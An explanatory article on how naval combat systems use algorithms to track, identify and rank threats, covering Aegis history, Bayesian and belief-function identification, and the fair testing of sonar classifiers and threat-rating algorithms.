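# Algorithmic decision support in naval operations and how its reliability is checked

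## How a ship's command team decides, and where algorithms enter

Algorithmic decision support in naval operations is software that helps a warship's officers, and the headquarters staff who direct warships, understand what is around them and choose a response. The software combines reports from radars and other sensors, identifies the aircraft and vessels detected, ranks the dangerous ones and proposes a weapon or decoy, which it also fires on some settings. Related tools interpret radar signals, monitor a ship's networks for intruders and draft plans. The US Navy has used computers for air defence at sea since the early 1960s, but components that learn from data are a recent addition.

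A crew that fails to recognise an incoming missile may lose the ship, but a crew that mistakes a friendly or civilian aircraft for an attacker may shoot it down, as the American cruisers Vincennes did in 1988 and Gettysburg did in 2024. Crews have little time to tell the difference. *SHIP SELF-DEFENSE SYSTEM (SSDS)*, a training text for the sailors who run shipboard weapon controls, puts the time between first detecting an anti-ship cruise missile and engaging it at less than a minute. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers about 40 kilometres in a minute.

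### The combat information center

The crew directs the ship's defence from the combat information center, a compartment full of consoles that British sailors call the operations room. *Division Officer Training*, an undated US Navy course for junior officers, lists five jobs for the people who work there: gathering, processing, displaying, evaluating and passing on information. The course uses "evaluating" to mean weighing everything available to reach a decision, which may then go to command as a recommendation. Decision aids, meaning software that informs or recommends while a person decides, were therefore added to a process in which people already recommended actions to other people.

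The commanding officer is responsible for the ship but cannot always be in the compartment, so the tactical action officer directs the ship's fighting on the commanding officer's behalf. The commanding officer appoints tactical action officers in writing and usually authorizes them to release weapons. A watch officer runs the compartment during peacetime steaming, and the tactical action officer takes charge in wartime or when the crew goes to battle stations.

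| Station | Main work |
|---|---|
| Tactical action officer | Evaluates the situation, directs the defence, usually holds authority to release weapons |
| Combat information center watch officer | Runs the watch; makes sure that sensors and weapons have the right settings for the expected threat |
| Detection and tracking supervisor | Oversees the operators who enter, follow and identify contacts; answers for the accuracy of the data |
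| Identification operator | Works under the tracking supervisor on the identity of each contact |
| Electronic warfare supervisor | Matches intercepted radar and radio emissions to contacts; reports threatening ones at once |
| Ship's weapons coordinator | Passes engagement orders from the tactical action officer to the gun and missile teams |
| Air intercept controller | Guides the fighter aircraft assigned to the ship |

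The course's air warfare sheet still lists the F-14 as a carrier fighter, though the US Navy retired it in 2006, so some of these titles will have changed.

### One contact, from echo to order

*An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) retells a fictional night engagement that engineers and naval officers wrote while designing the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS), which runs the defences of American carriers and amphibious ships. The story shows the intended order of events. It is not evidence of performance, since the system's designers wrote it and everything in it works.

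Three amphibious ships lie off a coast, near a dense stream of commercial air traffic. Their radars receive echoes from every aircraft in the stream and from land. Other receivers (electronic support measures) pick up other parties' radar and radio emissions. The ships also get reports from allied ships and aircraft over data networks such as Link 16.

The combat management system, the software that joins a ship's sensors, displays and weapons, sorts these measurements into tracks. A track is the running record of one contact. Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, calls it the system's "sum total knowledge of an individual object", covering position and velocity, class (aircraft, cruise missile, debris), type where known, and identity. Each track should match one physical object, but it may not if objects fly close together, turn sharply or are detected by the radar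 only at long intervals.

The next step is to identify the contact. The ship can send an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. If there is no answer, *Division Officer Training* warns, the aircraft may be hostile, neutral, or friendly with a broken transponder, so the crew has to add other evidence, such as where the contact came from and how it is flying. In Whitely's story, one aircraft leaves the commercial stream, and its label changes from "unknown, assumed friendly" to "unknown, assumed hostile". When the radars detect missiles separating from it, the label becomes "positive hostile".

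In threat evaluation, the software estimates how dangerous each track is and ranks the tracks accordingly. The next step, weapon assignment, is choosing which defensive measure to use against which threat, and when. According to Bath, a system first identifies which missiles, guns or electronic measures could defeat the threat, then selects among them by predicted effectiveness and by how many remain aboard. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for combat system manuals, describes the same sequence, from detection through tracking and identification to threat evaluation and the pairing of threats with weapons.

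The order to engage comes last. Each tactical action officer in the story receives an alert, evaluates the targets and engages them in a semi-automatic mode, then switches to full automatic for the final kills. One ship, which has no connection to the data network, survives because its own system automatically launches a missile at the attacker that got through the outer defences.

Each step takes the previous step's output as its input, so an error in one step can carry through to later ones. If an operator or a rule labels an airliner "hostile", the ranking and the weapon assignment can both run as designed and still produce a recommendation to shoot it down.

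### Rules, optimisation and learning

The algorithms along this chain differ in how they work and how they fail. The oldest and plainest are written rules. A doctrine statement is a rule the crew enters in advance to set how the combat management system treats tracks that meet stated conditions. An invented example is "if a track is closing on the ship, is faster than a set speed and gives no IFF reply, alert the tactical action officer". Bath describes doctrine as where a system holds the crew's prior knowledge, including the likely enemy, its weapons and how an attack would probably unfold. The crew can load different statements for a quiet transit and for a tense strait. According to *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, the crew enters doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions". A large advantage of rules is that anyone can read them before trusting them. But a rule covers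 only the situations its author thought of, and it triggers just as promptly when the speed or identity it receives is wrong.

Optimisation algorithms search for the choice that makes a stated quantity as large or as small as possible within given limits. They suit the scheduling of a ship's defence, where a limited number of missiles, launchers and guidance radars must be shared among several threats. The schedule changes whenever a new threat appears or an engagement ends. Tracking also involves optimisation. A filter that gives more weight to past measurements produces smoother tracks and better long-range predictions, but it lags when the target turns. Giving more weight to the newest measurement reduces the lag but makes the track jitter. Designers choose the balance that minimises error for a given job, and Bath reports that most combat systems filter the same data differently for different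 jobs. An optimiser's results are only as good as the quantity chosen and the estimates used. If the estimate of a missile's chance of a hit is too high, the optimiser will produce a schedule suited to better missiles than the ship has.

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules. Five American destroyers are to get AI software for detecting vessels, according to Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026), and detectors of that sort normally learn from labelled examples. Learning suits problems where people can recognise the answer but cannot write down how they do it. Nobody can check a learned component by reading it, so testers run it on many examples and count the errors. The result is reliable only to the extent that those examples resemble what the ship will meet. In *Principles for the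 Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense who broadly favours weapons with autonomous functions, tells commanders not to expect too much of AI because of its "brittleness when confronted by unexpected circumstances".

Sailors usually encounter these kinds of algorithm together. For example, a learned detector may create a track, a written rule may label it, and an optimiser may assign a missile to it.

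### How much the software does by itself

A crew can give the same kind of algorithm different roles. In the most limited role, the software only displays tracks, and people do the rest. It may instead recommend a track to engage and a weapon to use, then wait for an officer to act. Work calls this arrangement a human in the loop.

Software may also select and engage targets on its own while a person watches and can stop it, an arrangement Work calls a human on the loop. The automatic mode of Aegis, the combat management system of American cruisers and destroyers, works this way. It is meant for raids too large for operators to handle one missile at a time. The crew can take back control quickly, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. American naval officers have long followed a similar practice called "command by negation", in which a subordinate reports an intended action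 and carries it out unless a superior objects.

Finally, software may act alone. Work's example is CAPTOR, an American mine that entered service in 1979. Once in place and switched on, it listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and could release its torpedo without further human involvement. Few shipboard systems work this way for long. But the line between a veto and no veto depends on time, and a supervisor with four seconds to object has less of a veto than the diagram shows. Navies and governments have rules on how much autonomy to allow.

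One product can fill several of these roles. According to the training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, the Ship Self-Defense System can serve as a decision aid that goes as far as recommending when to engage, or as an automatic weapon system that fires missiles, jams and launches decoys. The setting that switches between these modes also changes how serious an error is. A wrong identity on a display may take up half a minute of an operator's attention, while the same error in automatic mode may destroy an aircraft and kill everyone in it. Test results good enough to justify using the system as a display are therefore not good enough to justify automatic fire, even when the code is identical.

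### From the Naval Tactical Data System to the Integrated Combat System

Navies began putting computers on ships because crews had too many contacts to plot by hand. Kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 had strained these crews, and jets and missiles added to the strain. In 1956 the US Navy began developing the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS), a smaller system related to the computer network then being built to defend North American airspace. It started operating in the early 1960s. The Computer History Museum's *Managing the Threat* describes how it combined radar, sonar and communications data on shared displays. According to Boslaugh's *Legacy of NTDS*, the first production contract covered 16 ships.

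Some of the officers due to receive the system objected to it. ETHW's *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, a first-hand history from an engineering archive, describes officers who came to the project office to say they would take their new ship to sea with the system switched off. The project's staff replied that they had designed it as an aid to judgment. Navies still say this, but it is harder to say how far it holds when officers have only seconds to act on a recommendation.

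Aegis came out of a study of faster defence against anti-ship missiles. *Combat Systems Engineering & Integration* (2013), from the US Navy research centre magazine Leading Edge, attributes its success to having a single project office design the whole system, from radar to missile, rather than joining separate products as had been done before. The command software in Aegis grew out of the threat evaluation and weapon assignment functions of the Naval Tactical Data System. More than 120 ships in several navies now carry Aegis, according to Lockheed Martin's *Aegis Combat System*. American carriers and amphibious ships received a different system, the Ship Self-Defense System. The Navy demonstrated it at sea in 1993, six years after missiles hit the frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf while the United States was not at war.

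The US Navy wants to end that split with the Integrated Combat System, a single set of software for all its surface ships that does not depend on particular hardware. In February 2023 it was still a concept. In *How the US Navy is creating the ‘nirvana of one combat system’*, Eckstein (2023) reported that Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, then director of surface warfare, hoped the systems on a group of ships would jointly choose a course of action based on each ship's position and remaining munitions, with decision aids to help people keep up. The Navy chose Lockheed Martin as developer that September, and Lockheed Martin (2023) said it would use AI to manage upgrades.

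Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in May 2026 that it had delivered the first version built for the Integrated Combat System. This version is an Aegis release with a redesigned display component and a new software foundation, so the new system is still largely Aegis for now. A single version for the whole surface fleet remains a goal. The company promises updates and certifications every six months. Faster updates bring faster repairs, but an error rate that testers measured on one version may not hold for the next.

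### What it means for a decision aid to be reliable

A decision aid is reliable when it gives correct advice in time to use, at a known error rate, in the conditions where the ship will use it. A commander needs this kind of reliability when deciding whether to act on a recommendation. Engineers often use the word to mean how long hardware such as a radar or computer runs before it breaks, but a console can run for an entire deployment without a fault and still display wrong identities throughout.

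A decision aid can miss a real threat, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting a harmless contact as a threat. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Thomas (2001), in *SSDS MK 2 COMBAT SYSTEM INTEGRATION*, writes that self-defence needs threatening tracks to appear on the display rapidly, but with a "well-controlled rate" of false ones. If the software waits for more radar echoes before declaring a track, fewer false tracks appear, but the crew loses seconds, and correct advice that arrives too late for a launch is in practice a miss.

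How far an officer can trust alarms from the same software depends heavily on where it is used. Suppose a hypothetical aid flags 99 of every 100 attackers and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless aircraft. Near a busy airway, with 2,000 harmless flights for every attacker, about two in three alarms are false. In open ocean, with 20 harmless flights for every attacker, only about 2 in 100 are false.

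Even the quality of the track picture needs more than one measure. Bath lists those the American services agreed on for air tracks, including whether every object has a track, tracks persist, positions are accurate and different ships hold the same picture. Identity has separate scores for completeness (no track is still labelled "unknown") and accuracy (the labels are right). A system could reach full completeness by guessing, but in a crowded sky "unknown" is often a more useful label than a guess.

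Nobody can measure all this by firing missiles at crewed ships, so much of the evidence comes from computer models, which also need checking. Engineers verify a model by confirming that it does what its specification says. They validate it by comparing it with reality, such as the flight of an actual missile, and judging whether the match is close enough. Accreditation is a responsible authority's formal decision to accept the model for a stated use. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which Scharre (2023) reproduces, requires verification, validation and realistic testing of the weapon systems themselves. Accreditation for one use does not cover another, so a model accredited for raids over open water needs a new justification before anyone relies on it for a ship close to shore, where echoes from land clutter the radar.

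## Combining sensor reports and identifying contacts

Threat evaluation and weapon assignment both depend on reliable tracks. Software uses geometry and timing to keep each track on a single real object. It weighs evidence to identify the object, including evidence from equipment that may be faulty.

### From detections to a track

A radar detection gives only a range and a direction at a certain time. It does not show which aircraft reflected the pulse. Tracking software works that out in a cycle that repeats each time the radar covers the same patch of sky.

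The software first predicts where each tracked object should be. Suppose an aircraft is 40,000 metres away and closing at 250 metres per second, and the radar scans it every four seconds. The software predicts that the aircraft will be 39,000 metres away at the next scan. The aircraft may change speed between scans, so the software attaches an expected error to the prediction, say 100 metres.

The next look produces a detection at 39,150 metres, from a radar whose own typical error is 50 metres. To judge whether the detection belongs to the track, the software compares the 150-metre gap with the two errors:

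150² / (100² + 50²) = 1.8

The square root of 1.8 is about 1.3, so the gap is about 1.3 times what these errors would typically produce, and the match is plausible. Designers set a limit called a gate, often around three on this scale, and the software does not use detections beyond it to update a track.

Several detections may fall inside several gates. Suppose detection 1 lies 50 metres from track A and 70 metres from track B, while detection 2 lies 60 metres from A and 300 metres from B. If the software takes the closest pair first, A gets detection 1 and B is left with a detection 300 metres away. Swapping them gives gaps of 60 and 70 metres, so many trackers score the whole set of matches together. Joint probabilistic data association instead updates each track with a weighted average of every detection in its gate. Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps several possible matchings open until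 later detections fit one of them best.

Once it has a match, the software updates the track. The standard method, a Kalman filter, takes a weighted average of the prediction and the detection, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. Here the detection gets a weight of 100² / (100² + 50²), or 0.8. The new estimate is 39,120 metres, and the expected error falls to about 45 metres.

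A detection that fits no existing track starts a tentative one, which the software confirms only if more detections follow. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) reports that, for drones tracking containers at sea, gates and rules of this kind removed short-lived false tracks and left a small set of lasting ones.

### Adding tracks from other ships

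ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, lists seven kinds of sensor input that a civil air traffic system can merge into one track per aircraft. Several rely on the aircraft's own transmissions. A warship must also merge sensor reports into tracks, but the aircraft it tracks may transmit nothing, and the ship's sensors are moving.

When a track arrives over Link 16, the software converts it to the ship's own coordinates and projects its position forward to the present time. It then tests whether the remote track and a local one describe the same object, much as it tests a detection against a track. If they match, it joins them under one track number.

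The accuracy of the conversion depends on how accurately each ship records its own position and heading. If another ship's heading reference is off by one degree, an aircraft it reports at 100 kilometres will appear about 1.7 kilometres from its true position. The test may then fail, so that one aircraft appears as two.

Merging can also make a track look more accurate than it is. Averaging two independent estimates that are each off by about 100 metres reduces the error to about 71 metres. But one ship's track may already include measurements it received from the other over the network. In the extreme case, the two estimates are copies and the true error is still 100 metres, though a merge that assumes they are independent would report 71. The container-tracking drones used a method called covariance intersection, which allows for shared information and gives a cautious estimate of the error.

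### How tracks go wrong

A duplicate track wastes operators' attention and may waste a missile. It can also split the evidence about a friendly aircraft, so that one track gets the IFF reply while the other stays "unknown".

Swapped tracks are harder to notice. When two aircraft pass close to each other, both detections fall inside both gates, and each track may continue on the wrong aircraft. If this happens, the display still shows two smooth tracks with accurate positions, but their labels are swapped. In the drone study, another tracker located objects about as accurately as the proposed one but lost their identities more often.

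A contact's identity label can also become outdated without any tracking error, if the evidence changes after an operator assigns the label and nobody revisits it. For example, if one track covers a group of aircraft and the group splits up, the "friendly" label stays with whichever aircraft the track follows.

More sensitive detectors do not always improve tracking. *DMSORT* (2025), a paper on tracking vessels by camera, found that a better detector missed fewer vessels but generally produced more identity switches and broken tracks, because it also picked up half-hidden and closely spaced objects. The paper describes this as a good trade-off. It probably is for collision avoidance, where seeing every vessel matters most, but this is less clear when permission to fire depends on how a contact is labelled.

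Surface contacts are a useful test of matching because most merchant ships broadcast their identity and position over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Software can attach that identity to a radar track if it matches the two correctly. In *NavEYE* (2026), the best of four methods reached a precision of 83%, so about one declared match in six was wrong. Joint probabilistic data association and multiple hypothesis tracking did worse. In narrow channels and ports, where a warship has the most civilian traffic around it, they more often linked one object to several others or crossed the links between neighbours.

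Even a correct match to an AIS broadcast provides only the information the ship chose to send, and crews can switch AIS off or falsify it. *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) proposes checking the broadcasts against radio emissions that satellites detect, but it evaluates the method on synthetic radio data.

To count such errors, testers need to know the true position of every object. *Stone Soup* (2025) used the positions that real aircraft broadcast as the truth, then simulated several sensors' detections of them and added false echoes. This method produces realistic traffic easily, but airliners seldom manoeuvre like attackers.

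### Weighing identity evidence with Bayes' rule

If the tracks are sound, Bayes' rule can help identify a contact. It starts from a prior probability, the chance that the contact is hostile before the new evidence arrives, and adjusts it according to how often hostile contacts produce that evidence compared with friendly ones.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 contacts, 50 are hostile and 950 are friendly. Hostile contacts fail to answer identification friend or foe (IFF) 99% of the time, so an average of 49.5 hostile contacts are silent. If the equipment works well and friendly contacts fail to answer only 2% of the time, an average of 19 friendly contacts are silent too. The probability that a silent contact is hostile is then 49.5 / (49.5 + 19), or about 72%.

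If a fault makes friendly aircraft fail to answer 50% of the time, 475 of them will be silent. The probability that a silent contact is hostile then falls to 49.5 / (49.5 + 475), or about 9%, even though the contact behaves the same way and the operator sees the same missing reply.

An aid that still uses the 2% figure will report 72% when the correct answer is 9%, even if its arithmetic is right. The aid therefore needs the current condition of the IFF equipment as an input, along with the reply. This matters in practice, since the Gettysburg had faults in its identification equipment on the night it shot down a friendly fighter.

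The prior matters too, as it does for alarms near a busy airway. If only one contact in 200 is hostile, silence with working equipment raises the chance that a contact is hostile to only about 20%. Someone has to choose that prior from intelligence or recent experience in the area, and two reasonable officers may choose differently.

Bayes' rule extends easily to further evidence, as long as each new piece is independent of the last. Suppose a second ship also queries the aircraft and gets no reply. If the software counts that as fresh evidence, the 72% rises above 99%. But a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder will answer neither ship, so the second silence adds very little.

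STANAG 4162 is a NATO standard for combining identification data. *Object Recognition and Identification Using ESM Data* (2016) cites a 2001 version. A shared procedure helps ships compare results, but each ship still has to supply accurate numbers.

### Belief functions and the Horizon prototype

A sonar operator may be fairly sure that a contact is a submarine but have no idea which kind. Dempster-Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability, lets the software represent partial evidence like this by assigning belief to the whole set "some kind of submarine" without dividing it among the types. The software can also leave part of the belief uncommitted.

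The documented naval example is Horizon, a prototype from the late 1990s for classifying submarine sonar contacts. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (Mansell, 1997) describes how it combined sonar, periscope sightings, radar, intercepted emissions and intelligence reports. Its database linked each class of vessel to attributes such as country, speed and number of engines, so a report about a contact's engines could be used as evidence of its class.

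Horizon asked for a confidence level for each source. "Certain" left a report untouched, "probable" moved 20% of its belief to uncommitted, and "possible" moved 40%. Suppose, in an invented example, that a contact is a diesel submarine, a nuclear submarine or a merchant ship. A "probable" source reports a submarine. A "possible" source reports a diesel engine, which in this example rules out the nuclear submarine. Dempster's rule multiplies the beliefs and assigns each product to whatever the two reports have in common:

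| | Diesel engine (0.6) | Uncommitted (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Submarine (0.8)** | Diesel submarine: 0.48 | Either kind of submarine: 0.32 |
| **Uncommitted (0.2)** | Diesel submarine or merchant ship: 0.12 | Any of the three: 0.08 |

The result is 48% support for a diesel submarine, 0% against it, and 52% uncommitted. Horizon displayed all three figures. An officer can see from them that the evidence supports a diesel submarine but is limited, which a single percentage would not show.

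Dempster's rule gives poor results when sources contradict each other. Suppose one source assigns 99% to a merchant ship and 1% to a submarine, and another assigns 99% to a fishing boat and 1% to a submarine. The submarine is the only identification supported by both. The rule discards the conflicting combinations and scales up what remains, so it assigns 100% to a submarine, although each source assigned it only 1%.

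Discounting mostly corrects this. If both sources are only "probable", the same calculation gives 44% each to the merchant ship and the fishing boat, about 1% to the submarine, and leaves 11% uncommitted. Horizon also offered a variant by the theorist Philippe Smets, which keeps the conflict and assigns it to an "unknown" outcome, 64% in this example. A high "unknown" value is a good reason for an officer to look again because, according to Mansell, it may mean that the evidence conflicts, or that the vessel is missing from the database or disguising its signature.

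Discounts serve much the same purpose as the IFF failure rate in the Bayesian example, and they too are only as reliable as someone's judgment of the source. Mansell observed that uniformed personnel tended to overstate their belief in a conclusion and then to be cautious about their confidence in that belief. Discounting can also leave a weak case inconclusive, and Mansell suggested training operators to repeat the calculation without discounting in such cases. This is risky advice, because an inconclusive answer may be correct, and an operator who recalculates until the software gives a conclusive one has removed the safeguard.

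Dependent reports are as much of a problem here as under Bayes' rule. Two intelligence reports that quote the same informant are one piece of evidence, and Horizon relied on people to notice this. It had a separate rule for reports that the operator suspected were related, but the rule's usefulness was still under study. Horizon also highlighted the report with the most influence on the result, so the operator could discount or remove it and recalculate.

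The number of possible sets causes a more technical difficulty. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* simulates identification among 135 platforms, which form more than 10⁴⁰ sets. Practical systems therefore use approximations. *Design of a Framework to Facilitate Decisions Using Information Fusion* (2015) summarises an algorithm that turns sensor reports into beliefs, combines them by Dempster's rule and trims the results to a manageable size. In parallel, the algorithm chooses an identity by dividing the belief in each set equally among its members. In the example above, this gives the diesel submarine about 73%. That figure is convenient for a decision, but it no longer shows that more than half of the belief was uncommitted.

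Mansell accepts that probability could do the job but prefers belief functions because they handle evidence at different levels of detail more naturally. On reliability, Horizon is evidence only that the method can run and display its reasoning. Mansell tried it on a limited set of synthetic data and reported computing times but no rate of correct classifications.

### Learned classifiers for sonar

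Horizon took in conclusions that operators and other equipment had already reached. A learned classifier works at an earlier stage, turning a few seconds of underwater sound into a label such as "tanker". Its usual input is a spectrogram, an image showing how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time.

*From Continuous Deployment to Queryable Dataset* (2026) found that ships' sounds were typically weak against the background noise, even at their closest approach to the hydrophone (an underwater microphone). The sounds also varied with each ship's hull, propeller and load.

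*From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (2026) lists models with accuracies between 92% and 99% on DeepShip, a public collection of recordings from 265 cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs. Much of the apparent skill in results like these may come from how researchers divide the recordings between training and test data. If the same ship appears in both, a network can score well by memorising that ship.

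Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, used recordings of 4,218 vessels off western Canada to measure how much a network's accuracy drops when no ship appears in both the training and test data. On a balanced set of four ship types plus background noise, their best network was right 83% of the time when they split the clips at random and 66% of the time when they kept the ships separate. On an older data set, the same kind of network fell from 89% to 42%.

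Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*. Their small network reached 99% on one collection whose clips they could not trace to the original recordings. On DeepShip, with each recording confined to one part of the data, its F1 score was 0.72. (F1 combines how many of a type the network finds with how often it is right when it names that type, and 1 is perfect.) They also tried to reproduce a published DeepShip accuracy of 95% and got 62%, but they could not identify the cause because the original paper left out too many details.

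Even 0.72 may be too high, because DeepShip has 609 recordings of 265 ships, so separate recordings can be of the same ship. When Hashemi and colleagues split DeepShip by recording, they got an F1 of 0.70, close to Soti and colleagues' result. When they split it by ship, the F1 fell to 0.56.

More recordings of the same ships will not improve accuracy much. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships added about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, while doubling the hours of audio added about one. If that trend held, going from 66% to 90% would take more than nine doublings of the number of ships, to around two million.

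A classifier at sea will meet ships of types it never trained on. It should reject those, but an ordinary classifier has no label for "none of these". *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Ding and Jiang, 2026) tested whether systems could both label known types correctly and reject unknown ones, first under simulated changes of noise and equipment, then on a second collection of recordings from different waters. A system had to do both well to score high. The paper's own method scored 57, equivalent to doing each task correctly 57% of the time. An ordinary network that rejected clips when its confidence was low scored about 14, so it must have failed nearly always at one of the two tasks. Low confidence is evidently a poor sign that a ship is unfamiliar.

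They also found that automatic adjustment can make identification less accurate. Some methods retune the network on the latest batch of sound to cope with differences from its training data. Without retuning, the network identified 69% of known ships correctly. Retuning raised this to about 72% when the batch mixed many ships. But sonar usually picks up one passing ship for minutes at a time, and when the clips came in that order, retuning lowered accuracy to about 42%.

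These numbers do not transfer directly to a navy's own sonar. DeepShip contains recordings of four kinds of civilian ship, whereas submarines are designed to be quiet. Navies have better recordings but do not publish them. The public results still show how far a score can fall when the test is fair, so a navy should ask its suppliers how they split their data between training and testing.

Most of these classifiers also give an officer little to check, less than Horizon did. According to *From Signals to Evidence* (2026), they typically output a label, sometimes with a confidence score, without indicating which sounds support the label.

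### Sonobuoys and cameras at sea

Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX uses machine learning to classify sounds picked up by sonobuoys, the floating listening devices that aircraft drop to find submarines. Peck (2026) reported in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* that the US Navy tried it on MH-60R helicopters off Hawaii in July 2026. Lockheed Martin (2026) says a crew can manage eight sonobuoy feeds at once, twice as many as before. When a new sound turns up, operators on the ground label it, retrain the model in under five minutes and send the update to the helicopter.

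The company's announcement gives no error rates. Fabey, in *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, quotes a Lockheed Martin engineer who said the system cut seven and a half minutes from the initial detection phase in an earlier trial against a standard training target. Faster detection would be valuable, but that figure does not measure how often the system mistakes a whale or a trawler for a submarine. The announcement also does not report whether a retrained model still recognises the sounds it could identify before. If an operator labels a sound wrongly, fast retraining spreads the mistake quickly.

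Missing error rates also make it hard to combine a classifier's label with other evidence. Suppose 5% of contacts are submarines and a classifier flags 90% of them. If it also flags 5% of other contacts, about 49% of its alerts are submarines. If it flags 30% of other contacts, about 14% are. Without the false-alarm rate, even an experienced sonar supervisor using Bayes' rule cannot tell these cases apart.

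Cameras are spreading in the same way. Naval News' *MARTAC USVs Gain Real-Time Machine Vision from SEA.AI* (2026) describes unmanned boats that classify contacts on board, without anyone watching the video. Applied Intuition's Intelligent Perception System, announced in October 2026 for five American destroyers, keeps people involved. Naval Today reports that it uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify vessels, and alerts the crew to those on potentially dangerous courses. An earlier prototype collected thousands of hours of training data, and the Navy will be able to update the models without bringing the ships into port.

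That announcement contains no error rates for detection or classification either. The risk depends partly on who uses the output. Sailors on the bridge can often check an alert by looking out the window, at least by day and in clear weather. The system also sends its classifications and predicted movements to the combat information center, which has no windows, so the crew there can't check them by sight.

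## Ranking threats and recommending a response

A contact's urgency depends on what it is doing as well as what it probably is. An unidentified aircraft diving toward the ship needs an immediate response, while a hostile patrol aircraft flying away can usually wait. Threat evaluation ranks the tracks by danger, and weapon assignment then allocates the ship's missiles, guns and decoys to them.

*A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (Naeem, Masood and colleagues, 2009) splits danger into capability and intent. Capability is the harm a contact could do, which software can estimate from its type, speed and weapons. Intent is whether the people controlling it mean to do that harm, and software can only infer this from behaviour such as heading, altitude and speed. The inference is often weak, because an airliner descending toward a coastal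 airport and an aircraft starting an attack may fly nearly the same path for several minutes.

Software that ranks tracks dates back to at least 1994, when Dennehy, Nesbitt and Sumey's *Real-Time Three-Dimensional Graphics Display for Antiair Warfare Command and Control* described an American prototype that ranked every track by the threat it posed to a group of ships. Such a group's sensors might detect more than 100 aircraft at once. The ranking showed watch officers which tracks to look at first, but the officers still assessed the tracks.

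### How experienced crews judge an aircraft

After the attack on the Stark and the shootdown by the Vincennes, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its prototype display ranked tracks automatically, but experienced Navy personnel found the ranking algorithm too simple. Liebhaber and Feher (2002), in *Air Threat Assessment*, describe a replacement that follows the steps experienced people used to judge aircraft. The participants they studied had spent an average of about three and a half years at sea in air defence roles on Aegis ships.

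The participants drew on 18 cues in all, but typically used only 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. Liebhaber and Feher weighted each cue by how often and how early people used it. Six stood out:

| Order | Cue | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Origin | The country the aircraft most likely came from |
| 2 | IFF mode | Transponder signals suggesting a friendly or neutral aircraft |
| 3 | Intelligence report | Anything already known about the aircraft or expected in the area |
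| 4 | Altitude | Height, and whether the aircraft is climbing or descending |
| 5 | Proximity to an airlane | Distance from a known commercial route |
| 6 | Radar emissions | The type of radar the aircraft is using |

Speed, course, range and visible weapons were among the cues with less weight.

People began by guessing the kind of aircraft, such as an airliner or a military jet, and the guess determined which cues they checked. Liebhaber and Feher call this starting point a template, which consists of a set of cues, the expected range of values for each, and a baseline threat rating. The better an aircraft matched its template, the lower people rated the threat.

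Participants showed no sign of switching templates when the evidence conflicted with their first guess. In about 36% of the cases with unexpected data, they kept their template by offering an explanation or a theory about the aircraft's intent. They also reacted more to particular cues than to the whole pattern, so one surprising value among the top six cues was likely to change the threat rating.

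### From template to rating

The algorithm rates each aircraft from 1 (low threat) to 7 (high). In a hypothetical case, it is using an airliner template with a baseline rating of 2 and an expected altitude of at least 20,000 feet. The algorithm always checks the six critical cues first. Five match the template and leave the rating at 2, but the sixth, altitude, does not, because the aircraft is at 10,000 feet.

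The algorithm now lowers its measure of how well the aircraft fits the template, by an amount that depends on the weight of the altitude cue. Separately, it raises the threat rating, for example from 2 to 3.

Because one of the six critical cues was unexpected, the algorithm also checks the other cues in the template, including speed. In coastal waters, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8. The aircraft's rating is therefore 3.2 at 250 knots and 4.8 at 500 knots, if nothing else changes it. Cues that match the template restore some of the lost fit, and the algorithm stops when the fit is back to 100% or no cues remain. Liebhaber and Feher took the size of each adjustment from experienced personnel, who judged how threatening particular values were.

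If all six critical cues are as expected, the algorithm stops without checking speed. This saves effort when there are many airliners in the area, and it matches what people did. But a contact on an air route with the expected altitude and transponder reply gets the same low threat rating at any speed.

The choice of template is a larger weakness. Liebhaber and Feher inferred from their data that people used templates, but did not study how people form or select them. Because the algorithm copies experienced people, if the template is wrong, it will compare all later evidence with the wrong expectations, much as they would.

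### Checking the algorithm against 17 officers

To test the algorithm, Liebhaber and Feher compared its ratings with those of 17 experienced air defence personnel from an earlier experiment. The correlation was .708, where 1 means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no such relationship. If the ratings were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 2 times in 100 (p = .022). The algorithm's ratings also stayed within the range of variation among the experts.

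In the standard calculation, a correlation of .708 gives a p-value of .022 with about ten data points and about .0015 with 17. So 17 was the number of people, and they probably rated only about ten tracks. With ten tracks, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.14 to 0.93, which is from very weak to very strong.

Even if 0.708 is exactly right, the algorithm accounts for only half of the variation in the experts' ratings (0.708² is about 0.5). The correlation would also be the same if the algorithm rated every track two points too high, but this error would set off far more alerts if the crew's alert threshold were 5.

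The test was not fully independent either. Its data came from an experiment in a study that had also supplied evidence on how much each cue mattered, so the algorithm had some advantage over one tested against the judgments of officers outside that study.

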